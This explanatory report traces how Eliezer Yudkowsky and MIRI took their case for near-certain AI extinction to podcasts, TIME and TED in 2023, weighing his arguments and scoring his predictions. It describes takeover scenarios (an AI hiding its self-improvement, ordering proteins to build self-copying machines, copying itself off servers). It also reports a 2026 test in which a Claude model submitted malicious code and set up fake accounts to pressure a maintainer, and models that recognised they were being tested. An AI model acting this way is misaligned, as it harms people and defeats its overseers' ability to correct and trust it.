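# How the case for near-certain AI doom reached the public in 2023

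## Who made the case in 2023, and where

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and decision theorist who has argued for more than two decades that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence would probably kill everyone. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. For most of that time, his readers were people already interested in the question, many of them users of LessWrong, the community blog he started in 2009. In 2023, he and MIRI took the argument to podcasts, TIME magazine and the TED stage, where it reached a much larger audience.

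The public heard a strong version of a more common worry. Many people in AI safety, the field of researchers, institutes and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, think such a catastrophe is possible and worth great effort to avoid. Yudkowsky thinks that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods will almost surely kill everyone. In this report, "near-certain doom" refers to his position.

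### The basic terms

The year's run of interviews began on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, where Yudkowsky defined a superintelligence as an AI that outdoes every person, and humanity as a whole, at every kind of mental work. He compared it to the best chess programs, which now play so well that a person who overrules their choice of move will do worse. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity in every subject, and anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken. He distinguished this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about breadth, meaning how many different things a system can do and how much retraining it needs to take on a new one. He said ChatGPT had some breadth and posed no danger of taking over the world.

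Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In his TED talk, Yudkowsky describes a more modest task, which is to shape a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone" (*a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*). He thinks researchers are nowhere near achieving even that.

Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk or x-risk, is the chance that AI kills all humans. A person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. It is a judgement that nobody can check against a record of past cases. The term began as insiders' slang, but by December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, was asking the seventeen participants in a Senate forum on AI to state theirs in thirty seconds or less. "Doomer",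 also from "doom", is an often hostile label for people who expect or warn of AI catastrophe.

### Why MIRI turned to the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked on "agent foundations", theoretical research meant to lay the groundwork for alignment, and from 2017 on a programme with more engineering in it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, recounted this history in its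 2024 strategy update.

Yudkowsky publicly declared defeat on 1 April 2022 in a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, that the right thing to do is still to maximize the odds of survival, and that the way to do that is to adopt the mindset of "dying with dignity". As an example of having no plan, Yudkowsky described a researcher at a leading company who finds signs that a new system may be preparing to deceive its operators. Nobody knows how to build a system that would not do so, the signs are uncertain, and competitors are close behind, so the managers go ahead.

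The post also foreshadowed what he did the following year. Much of it is a dialogue with an imaginary questioner, who asks whether it would be wiser to keep quiet, since fools might panic. Yudkowsky answers that he had tried for some time not to alarm people, that this had not worked, and that people would come slightly closer to surviving if they could discuss the matter openly.

The post's last answer calls the whole thing an April Fool's joke, in a way that leaves readers to decide whether it is one. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and that answer were jokes, and that MIRI had neither given up its work nor required its staff to adopt the post's mindset. TIME (2023) therefore took the title too literally when it wrote, in its profile of Yudkowsky for a list of influential people in AI, that MIRI was changing its mission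 to "Death With Dignity". It was right about the mood, though, as a spokesperson told the magazine that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings because AI will disrupt the future so much, for worse or for better, that ordinary retirement planning is moot. Another person in the field, in the reply quoted above, accepted the gloomy premises for the sake of argument and still found the framing depressing and likely to sap the effort it was supposed to encourage.

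OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryan Sean Adams, a co-host of Bankless, opened the interview with Yudkowsky by remarking that over 100 million people had apparently tried it. Yudkowsky said that others were starting to see dangers he had found obvious in 2015, and that he could now say what he thought without people immediately dismissing it.

The transcript of the Bankless podcast suggests that Eliezer Yudkowsky had no campaign in mind when he appeared on it in February 2023. He said he had come on as an experiment, expected the episode to do more harm than good, and thought that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. The response changed his mind. "I expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void," he told TIME, but people listened, and he "doubled down on that". TIME describes the change more simply, as a decision to tell people not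 to make AI at all, since he did not think anyone could make it safe.

MIRI also changed course in 2023. Its earlier outreach was aimed mostly at technical people who might do alignment research. That year it added two objectives, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and communication with a broad audience, and expected to rank both above research from then on. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, called public communication and policy change the institute's new top priority. One staff member, credited as Lisa, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought that research was what MIRI did best, and that technical arguments for regulators and company decision-makers were needed more than philosophical ones for the public.

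### What "near-certain" meant in numbers

According to TIME's profile, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 0% in April 2022. In 2023 he was slightly more optimistic because concern about AI was going mainstream, but he still saw a 99% chance that AI would wipe out all of humanity.

The 0% was a rounded number, as the arithmetic in Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post shows. The post measures progress in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the chance of survival is 1 in 1,000, the log odds are about −10 bits, and doubling the chance to 2 in 1,000 raises them to about −9. Both chances round to 0%, but the post counts the improvement as one bit of dignity. If the chance were exactly zero, the log odds would be minus infinity and no effort could raise them, so the scheme only makes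 sense for someone who thinks survival is possible, if barely. On Bankless, Yudkowsky also left survival possible. He said he had no winning strategy, but that if some world did survive, it might be because a listener had a better idea than the usual ones after hearing the episode.

Quick reports of the 99% figure tend to lose the distinction between a conditional claim and a forecast. Near-certain doom is a conditional claim about what happens if people build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky put it that way on David Pakman's political talk show: "if we do not somehow avoid doing this, we're all going to die." The 99% is a forecast, so it also depends on whether people go ahead. Someone who agreed that superhuman AI would kill everyone with 99% probability, but saw an even chance that governments would prevent anyone from ever building it, would have a p(doom) of about 50%. Yudkowsky's own figure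 was so high because he did not expect the world to stop, but his case for a ban needs only the conditional claim.

Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's estimates. In a small internal survey about a year before the "Death With Dignity" post, five researchers put the probability that AI would turn out disastrously at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to show much about the institute as a whole, but three of their estimates fall well short of near-certainty, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's observed at the time that most people working full-time on alignment had far lower estimates than his. MIRI's researchers disagreed even more about timing. When the institute polled most of them in the fall of 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, while one person expected it to take 52.

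### The appearances of 2023

Yudkowsky had spoken to general audiences before 2023. In 2018 he was a guest of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, and MIRI published the conversation as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. Adams had heard that conversation, and remarked on Bankless that Yudkowsky had never sounded so dire. In 2023 Yudkowsky received more invitations, from a wider range of people.

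The table is based on MIRI's list of media appearances, which gives only months. Exact dates and lengths come from TED's catalogue and the episode listings for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Fridman's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023) and EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Outlet | Format and length | Audience |
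|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Bankless | Podcast interview, 1 hr 38 min | Cryptocurrency investors |
| 29 March | TIME | Opinion article | General news readers |
| 30 March | Lex Fridman Podcast | Podcast interview, 3 hr 22 min | Large technology and science audience |
| 6 April | Dwarkesh Podcast | Podcast debate, 4 hr 3 min | Listeners who follow AI closely |
| April | TED | Stage talk, 10 min 32 s as released | Conference guests, later the general public |
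| 8 May | EconTalk | Podcast interview, 1 hr 18 min | Listeners interested in economics |
| May | The Logan Bartlett Show | Video interview, several hours | Start-up and technology investors |
| May | The Fox News Rundown | Podcast interview | General audience new to the subject |
| July | The David Pakman Show | Short interview | Left-leaning political audience |
| July | Bloomberg's *AI IRL* | Interview | Business audience |
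| July | The Spectator's *The Week in 60 Minutes* | Segment of a weekly programme | Readers of a conservative British magazine |
| July | Hold These Truths | Podcast conversation with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas | American conservatives |
| July | Conversations with Coleman | Roundtable hosted by Coleman Hughes, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus | General intellectual audience |

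The early audiences were mostly people comfortable with technology and very long conversations. The Bankless, Fridman, Dwarkesh Patel and EconTalk interviews alone ran to more than ten hours. Later invitations came increasingly from political and business outlets, on both the left and the right, and the slots tended to be shorter. TED was an extreme case. Yudkowsky told the audience that the organizers had invited him only the Friday before, and that he had six minutes and no slides. Most people could not see the talk for months. A local TEDx channel posted the recording too early, as the LessWrong user bayesed (2023) noted on 7 May in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and it was taken down. TED's own podcast carried *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023) on 11 July.

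Others at MIRI spoke too. Soares did his own Bankless episode in July, and in December Bourgon was a guest at the Senate forum where Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom). But Yudkowsky did nearly all of the talking to the general public, so audiences had trouble separating his manner from the institute's message.

Reliable audience figures are scarce. According to MIRI, the TIME article was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week, and a reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing. Undated copies of the YouTube pages show 294,537 views for Bankless and about 1.8 million for the Lex Fridman Podcast. These figures are best read as minimums because view counts only grow and leave out people who listened on podcast apps. They also count clicks, so they are a poor guide to how many people watched all three hours.

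### What else put extinction risk in the news

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He responded with his TIME article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

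At the beginning of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of the technology. Hinton had helped build the field he was warning about, while Yudkowsky, who attended neither high school nor college, had spent his career outside it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no ban.

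All of this happened within about ten weeks, in the same period as the TIME article and the longest of the podcasts, so a poll taken that summer would have picked up their combined effects. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public without being dismissed, had shifted toward taking extinction from AI seriously. MIRI did not claim most of the credit for this shift. The events that "seemed pivotal" to Bourgon were the one-sentence statement and the public statements of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural-network research.

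## What the long interviews told listeners

The Center for AI Safety warned of the danger in one sentence, while the long podcasts gave listeners the reasoning behind near-certain doom. Yudkowsky explained it most simply on Bankless, whose hosts had planned to spend part of the hour on cryptocurrency. He argued that a superintelligence would out-plan humanity, that training does not give an AI the goal its makers train it for, and that nobody yet knows how to set such a system even a narrow task safely. An AI that did not care about people would use their atoms for something else, and there would be no second try. Each step relied on an analogy on air, and the argument depends much more on some of these analogies than on others.

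### The argument on Bankless

Yudkowsky began with the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what people know about an asset, because cryptocurrency investors are familiar with it. He granted that it is not strictly true, but argued that even an arrogant investor who was realistic about their record would claim to know better than the market on perhaps one price in a million. Someone who could beat one price in ten would double their money every day, and nobody does. So a price is efficient relative to any one person, meaning that it already reflects what that person knows, even if it doesn't reflect everything there is to know. He then extended the idea from prices to actions, using the chess program Stockfish as an example, to reach his definition of a superintelligence.

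When Adams's co-host, David Hoffman, suggested that nobody could know what lies beyond the arrival of a superintelligence, Yudkowsky disagreed, again using chess. He argued that nobody can predict Stockfish's next move without playing at least as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. Likewise, he claimed, people could not predict a superintelligence's methods but could predict the outcome, a world arranged to suit its goals.

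The comparison with chess is a fair reply to people who want a pessimist to spell out exactly how AI would kill everyone. But chess is an easy case. Stockfish plays on a small board with fixed rules and nothing hidden, while an AI trying to defeat humanity would need materials, experiments and time, and Stockfish's success doesn't show how far thinking alone could reduce those needs. We also know what Stockfish is trying to do, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do. The forecast that people lose therefore also assumes that hardly any goal is best served by leaving them alive.

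Adams asked what people would notice, and Yudkowsky answered that they would mostly notice nothing because they would be dead. In his scenario, a laboratory gets much more money or a better algorithm, and its AI passes some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, after which the improvement snowballs. The AI keeps this secret. It emails a company that makes DNA and proteins to order and pays someone to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines of a diamond-like material that copy themselves using air and sunlight. A couple of days later, everybody falls dead in the same second.

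He offered this method as a minimum, since he had thought of it himself and something smarter might think of a better one. Lay listeners who thought the machines absurd could reject the whole argument because of them, although the chess comparison was meant to show that the particular method does not matter. One reader of the transcript searched the web for "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the machines, and found only him and people quoting him.

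To explain why such a system would want anything that harms people, Yudkowsky turned to evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection optimized human ancestors only to make more copies of their genes, including the copies their relatives carry. Yet humans didn't know what a gene was until scientists found out, and they enjoy sex but use condoms. If people had ended up with the goal of spreading their genes, he said, men would be fighting for the right to donate to sperm banks. Evolution also gave people a taste for honey, salt and fatty meat, which kept them alive, and they went on to invent ice cream, which satisfies those tastes better than anything their ancestors could find.

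Engineers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky expected the same gap between what they train for and what the system ends up wanting. When Adams asked for an example, Yudkowsky gave what he called a very unreliable wild guess, that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that meet its own definition of "human" and are easier to predict than real ones.

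The comparison with human evolution is the strongest of the analogies because it is a real case. It shows that optimizing a mind for a goal need not produce a mind with that goal. It is much weaker evidence of how often training misses, or by how much, because humans are only one example and natural selection is a different process from gradient descent. Yudkowsky admitted the difference on air but thought it made matters worse, because natural selection has to squeeze everything through the genome and so tends to find simpler solutions. Machine-learning researchers have attacked the comparison on technical grounds, and Patel soon put a plainer objection to Yudkowsky, that most people still want children.

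Adams then asked why it is so hard to align an AI with even basic morality. Yudkowsky replied that alignment is hard even for a task with no ethical content, such as making a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. The task needs a powerful AI because people have no technology that can build a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent one. Yudkowsky said nobody knows how to give that task to such a capable system and be sure it does nothing else drastic.

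The strawberry example cleared up the common misunderstanding that the worry is about teaching machines the finer points of human values. But it was not evidence, and listeners had to take Yudkowsky's word that the field lacks the method. He supported that claim by repeating the evolution story and adding a comparison with computer security. He argued that a team that has heard of security but doubts that it is very difficult has effectively no chance of writing a secure operating system, and that AI developers are in that position. The comparison describes the developers' attitude well enough, but people dispute whether alignment is as unforgiving as security, where an intelligent attacker looks for every flaw.

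Adams then asked why the AI would hate people. Yudkowsky replied with the interview's best-known line, saying it would neither hate nor love them, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". Adams wondered whether the AI might mostly ignore people, as people do ants. In the follow-up session, a listener asked why the AI would not leave Earth for somewhere more interesting. Yudkowsky said it could if it wanted to, but it would get a slightly earlier start on the rest of the universe if it first used up the readily available energy on the Earth's surface.

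He also answered the comparison with farm animals. People keep cows, he argued, because they cannot yet turn grass into meat any other way. They are smarter than cows but cannot yet match what natural selection produced in the cow. A superintelligence would outdo natural selection, so it would have no such reason to keep people.

This shows that usefulness would not protect humanity. Affection might. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but he denied that a little care would be easier to produce than a lot. A computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11, so someone must write the whole program. The comparison holds if caring about people is an intricate program that an AI either has or lacks. If an AI can pick up a weak, blurry version of human concern from the human writing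 it learns from, the comparison fails, and the atoms are no longer a reason to expect extinction. The argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier claim that nobody can put any particular goal into a system.

Yudkowsky ended his argument with the early history of AI. In the mid-1950s, a small group of scientists proposed that ten researchers could make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in two months. It took about 70 years. Yudkowsky did not think the scientists were stupid. He said new fields are always too optimistic, until experience corrects them and the people who remain become cynics who know why everything is hard. Alignment could follow the same pattern, he said, and people might solve it in 50 years if they had unlimited retries, but the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

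He compared the race between companies to a world in which anybody can build a nuclear weapon out of laundry detergent. The weapons spit out gold, and bigger ones spit out more, until one passes a size that nobody can calculate and sets fire to the atmosphere. The analogy shows why profit would push companies past the limit and why each success would reassure them. But it assumes a sharp threshold, which is contested. If dangerous systems fail in smaller ways first and engineers can apply lessons from weak systems to strong ones, people do get something like a second try.

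Yudkowsky expected little warning because programs had mastered Go so quickly. They went from matching professionals to beating the world champion in about a year, and about a year later a new system taught itself the game from nothing in three days. But a program can play Go against itself millions of times, and laboratory experiments cannot be sped up that way.

He also did not think his own errors offered much comfort. He told Adams that he was certainly wrong about something, but that when a rocket engineer makes a mistake, the rocket does not usually fly twice as high on half the fuel.

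### How the Bankless hosts took it

The hosts recorded their introduction after the interview and opened it with a warning: "don't listen to this episode if you're not ready for an existential crisis." Adams said the conversation had left him shaken, and that he wanted to refute some of it but did not know enough to disagree with any of it. He valued Yudkowsky's honesty the way a patient might value a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. Hoffman took it more lightly and said he was the sort of person who hears such things and gets on with his life.

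Adams and Hoffman, the hosts, had planned to end the interview with questions about crypto, the metaverse and AI, including whether a programmable money system might one day help AIs act against the people who made them. When they reached that part, Adams said it all felt pointless. "Nothing else mattered," he recalled in the introduction. At the end of the show he read out the usual legal warning that crypto is risky and listeners could lose everything, and Hoffman remarked that it was apparently not as risky as AI.

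Before that, Adams had asked some questions that he said came from the ten-year-old in him, thinking many listeners had the same ones. He asked whether people could build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky said no, because nobody knows how to make a good one, and the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody found out. Adams also asked whether everyone building AI could agree to be careful, as countries have managed not to use nuclear weapons since 1945. Yudkowsky thought that would be much harder. The heads of the major laboratories seemed to him openly contemptuous of the problem, and he thought politicians would rather hear about terrorists getting AI first than about everyone dying no matter who got it first. He added that scientists can calculate what a nuclear weapon will do, but not which AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone. He asked how the world could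 ever reach the point where the United States and China would jointly use nuclear weapons to stop Russia from building too large a cluster of AI chips. On Bankless he used this as an example of how hopeless the politics looked, and five weeks later TIME printed his call for a worldwide ban backed by force.

Adams asked how long humanity had. Yudkowsky said he had no idea, and noted that Enrico Fermi had thought nuclear chain reactions were 50 years away just two years before he built the first reactor. Yudkowsky said it might take three years or 15, but he couldn't see it taking 50 without some giant catastrophe in between. When Adams asked for a second opinion, Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom he called the main technical voice of opposition, and suggested the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Kelsey Piper and the economist Robin Hanson. Listeners therefore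 learned that informed people disagreed with him, though he had said a little earlier that those who knew the arguments and disagreed were suffering from the blind optimism of a young field.

The hosts questioned him closely, but mostly to understand, and when he had answered one objection they moved on to the next. Adams blamed himself for this and said they had been caught unprepared. Yudkowsky offered to come back and answer the audience's questions, and did so shortly after the episode came out.

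Listeners asked tougher questions. One objected that the disaster scenario relied on human hands to build the weapon. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would use people only until it had something faster, and that no technology exists until somebody clever enough invents it. Another pointed out that AI learns from human writing, which is full of human values. Yudkowsky called this a distant glimmer of hope. He said a system that predicts people well must understand a good deal about them, but nobody knows how to find the part of that understanding that corresponds to morality and make it govern the system's plans. Adams asked whether an AI could solve alignment for everyone. Yudkowsky thought this would not help, because a superintelligence would have to want to give a true answer, and making it want to is the alignment problem.

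Adams also passed on the complaint that this was just the latest doomsday cult. People had expected nuclear weapons and pandemics to end the world, and neither had. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating chances from a short record. Under this rule, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. If nuclear weapons are the only earlier case, n is 1, and the chance that AI destroys the world is one in three. Counting every other failed prophecy lowers the chance. His point was that people who know nothing about either technology can do no better than this, and that the remedy is to learn how the technology works, because studying the psychology of the people who talk about it gives no information about AI. This is a good reply to the charge of cultism, but it doesn't support near-certainty, which still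 depends on the five steps.

### What other interviewers pressed him on

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, interviewed Yudkowsky the day after the TIME article appeared. In the episode notes, he wrote that he spent four hours trying to find reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. This is the most useful of the interviews for anyone who already knows the argument. MIRI takes a similar view in its list of appearances, saying that the conversation has some good discussion but that it doesn't consider it the best first introduction.

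Patel started with evolution. Most people still want children, have them and look after their relatives, and he found that encouraging if it shows how a mind behaves after it escapes its training. Yudkowsky replied that it only showed people had not yet had better options. He imagined parents being able to have healthier, slightly brighter children by replacing all of their DNA with a sturdier material that stored different information. He thought people would accept once their friends were doing it, and would then no longer pass on their genes, which is what natural selection had optimized for. Patel thought most people would refuse, judging by how people behave now, while Yudkowsky was looking at how their choices change as their options grow. They did not settle the question, and no evidence from 2023 could have, since no one has been offered that choice.

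Yudkowsky was blunter with Patel about training on human text than he had been on Bankless. Patel argued that a system trained this way would start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor does not become the character he plays, and that a system learning to predict everyone on the internet is solving a problem no human has ever had to solve. He conceded that training on human text was better than starting from nothing. "Maybe you're an order of magnitude likelier," he said. "0% instead of 0%."

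The longest dispute was over a plan, popular at AI companies, to build systems of roughly human ability and have them work on aligning their successors. Patel argued that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception, because a proposal could pass every test while the system was too weak to hurt anybody and then fail once safety depended on it. He also said that people in the field had been unable for ten years to decide whether he or Christiano was right, even though both were honest humans. He asked how the same people would judge proposals from alien minds that might be lying. Patel answered that concrete proposals would be easier to compare than two people's general outlooks. He had a point, since neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had offered a finished design that anyone could test.

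Patel also argued that very clever people generally do the job they are given, citing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who built the bomb although he came to regret it. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer could not have got much more of what he wanted by disobeying, whereas someone designing a superintelligence could. This shifts the question from the AI's character to its opportunities, and explains why Yudkowsky thought the good behaviour of present systems proved so little.

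Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why Yudkowsky's theory could predict everyone's death but nothing else. He argued that an economist who predicted the collapse of civilization would have to get some smaller things right before anyone listened. Yudkowsky said that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them, and compared his critics to someone who gives a lottery ticket even odds because it will either win or lose. A person who doesn't know which numbers will come up should expect to lose. Yudkowsky thought most possible futures for the solar system's atoms contain no people, so being very uncertain about AI should make people pessimistic. But the lottery comparison works because everyone knows how many tickets there are and that each has the same chance. Nobody knows how many goals training might produce or how likely each one is, and Patel could reasonably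 say that engineers who choose the training data are not picking an AI's goals at random.

Patel still thought doom was unlikely after the interview. In his episode notes he directs listeners to the last part of the AI discussion, where he and Yudkowsky go through his main reasons. He did concede some points, including one against his own rule that wild conclusions need ironclad arguments. Yudkowsky got him to agree that designed things would eventually replace evolved ones almost everywhere, and Patel admitted that the rule would count against that belief too.

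Yudkowsky had dismissed political solutions in February, but he told Patel that he now thought a halt to AI development was worth asking for, because friends had told him that people outside the tech industry were open to it. Under his plan, governments would halt large AI projects, except for systems trained on biology and not on text from the internet, and scientists would use those systems to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Patel asked whether this raised his estimate of the chance of success above 1%. Yudkowsky said the plan had perhaps more than a 10% chance of being technically feasible, if people went about it in just the right way. He put the chance of a worldwide shutdown at no more than 50%, and the chance that the world would then carry out the plan at no more than 50%. He still told people not to put their hopes in the future.

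Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about the technology. He had not expected that simply making language models bigger would get as far as GPT-4, and he told Patel that he could no longer promise that GPT-6 would not end the world. He said much the same on an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released that week. He saw this as bad news because he thought that the simpler the method, the less anyone understood about what it produced. He missed the AI of 20 years earlier, when researchers could say why a program gave the answer it did. Patel suspected that no news could have cheered him up, and compared this to a witch trial in which any result leads to conviction. Yudkowsky said that a world full of more powerful versions of the programs of 2001 would have looked far better to him.

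Lex Fridman's approach was gentler. He kept looking for hope, argued for opening up GPT-4 to outside researchers, and asked what Yudkowsky would say to the young. Yudkowsky advised them not to count on a long life. To convey what it would mean for an AI to be smarter and faster than its makers, he asked Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking mind shut in a box on the internet of an alien civilization whose members moved very slowly. Unlike the chess comparison, this exercise puts listeners in the AI's position, but it also invites them to give the AI human motives, such as wanting to get out. The episode notes of the Lex Fridman Podcast list Yudkowsky's post "AGI Ruin" and George Williams's book on evolutionary theory, *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, which gave a general audience further reading on the evolution argument.

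Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts EconTalk, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for a little over an hour. According to the podcast's description, listeners would hear "why we should be very, very afraid". On LessWrong, a reader who commented under the post *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI* thought an hour was too short because Yudkowsky and the audience started so far apart. The reader suggested explaining the subject at five levels of difficulty, as *Wired* does in a video series.

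EconTalk listeners also heard a reply that same month, when the economist Tyler Cowen was Roberts's guest. According to the programme's summary, which Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he asked the worriers for a more convincing case. He also thought they were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain, an objection that went beyond Yudkowsky's chess and condom examples to the consequences of believing him.

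Yudkowsky's conversation with Dan Crenshaw moved on to what governments could do. According to the episode description from Hold These Truths with Dan Crenshaw (2023), they discussed programs that blackmail people, nano-robots that copy themselves, how China sees AI, how to build international coalitions to rein it in, and what Congress could do first without giving up useful research. Yudkowsky had treated international agreement as a fantasy in February, but in July he was discussing first steps toward it with a legislator.

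### What he predicted on air

Patel wanted forecasts that people could check before the world ended. Yudkowsky disliked giving dates and probabilities, and joked that anyone who bet each year that the world would not end would be right every year until the last. In the two interviews, he still made several statements specific enough to compare with later events.

| What Yudkowsky said in 2023 | Where | Position in early December 2026 |
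|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI would probably not stall after ChatGPT | Bankless | Correct |
| Language models are too unreliable to drive a car | Bankless | Correct about the models of the time |
| GPT-5 would more likely than not leave the world standing | Patel | Correct, but a weak test |
| 16% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Patel | It happened |
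| An AI might find security flaws in human-written code | Patel | Correct |
| Little new understanding of what goes on inside language models by 2026 | Patel | Arguable |
| Alignment would not be solved in a few years | Patel | Correct so far |
| Superintelligence possible in three years or 15, hardly 50 | Bankless | Open |
| Superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people | Bankless | Untested |

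Yudkowsky's remark about cars was more a description, and even a hope, than a forecast. He wanted the technology to get stuck at the level where it works 80% of the time and so never reach jobs that need 99.999% reliability, but he immediately added that he did not expect this. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they run on systems built for driving, with their own sensors and maps, not on a general chatbot.

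OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By November 2026 it had reached GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reviewed in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The world's survival is consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast, which put the probability of surviving GPT-5 above one half. Nearly everyone else also expected the world to survive, and with more confidence. If his figure was 90% and a sceptic's was 100%, the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

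The Olympiad gives a better comparison because it set Yudkowsky against a named opponent. He and Christiano had looked hard for a question on which they differed before finding this one, to which Christiano gave a probability of 8%. When Yudkowsky talked to Patel, prediction markets stood at about 30%, and he expected Christiano to win but claimed a slight moral victory. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, which put him one bit ahead on the logarithmic scale he used in "Death With Dignity", though both men did worse than the markets. The result supports his feeling that progress comes faster than careful people expect, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

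Patel had doubted that an AI could secretly copy itself off a company's servers, given the amount of data involved. Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that it would have to find a bug in human-written code, which surely could never happen. AI now finds bugs routinely. Anthropic reported in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. This supports Yudkowsky's point about AI's ability to find bugs, but the escape he imagined would also require an AI that wanted to leave.

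Yudkowsky had set up a prediction market on whether, by 2026, anyone would understand something inside language models that AI scientists of 2006 would not have recognized. His scorn for existing results, such as locating where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, left little doubt that he expected the answer to be no. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was going well enough for the company to build monitors on it. The difficulty is close to what Yudkowsky had described, though the progress on translation is more than he seemed to expect.

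Yudkowsky was right that a few years would not be enough for alignment. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test that July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer Claude models did this less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute said the incident caused no harm, which is slight evidence against the idea that the first serious failure must be the last. Yudkowsky would answer that the model was too weak to kill anyone, and that failures of weak systems teach little about strong ones.

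The most important predictions, including his most precise forecast, remain untested because nobody has built a superintelligence and weaker AIs have not killed anything like a million people. That forecast would fail if weaker systems caused a disaster on that scale first, or if a superintelligence arrived and let people live. If it proves correct, nobody will be alive to confirm it. His three-year figure for the arrival of superintelligence has passed, but he had offered it as one possibility among several. When he and Soares were guests of Sam Harris in September 2025, they still argued that superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity.

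## The TIME article and its call for a ban backed by force

In the article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide limit on AI that governments would back with military force, an idea he had treated as politically hopeless on Bankless. He spends most of the article explaining why such drastic enforcement might be justified. He first criticizes the six-month pause letter as too weak, then predicts extinction, and finally lists policies. Public debate focused mostly on two sentences in that list.

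### Why six months was too little

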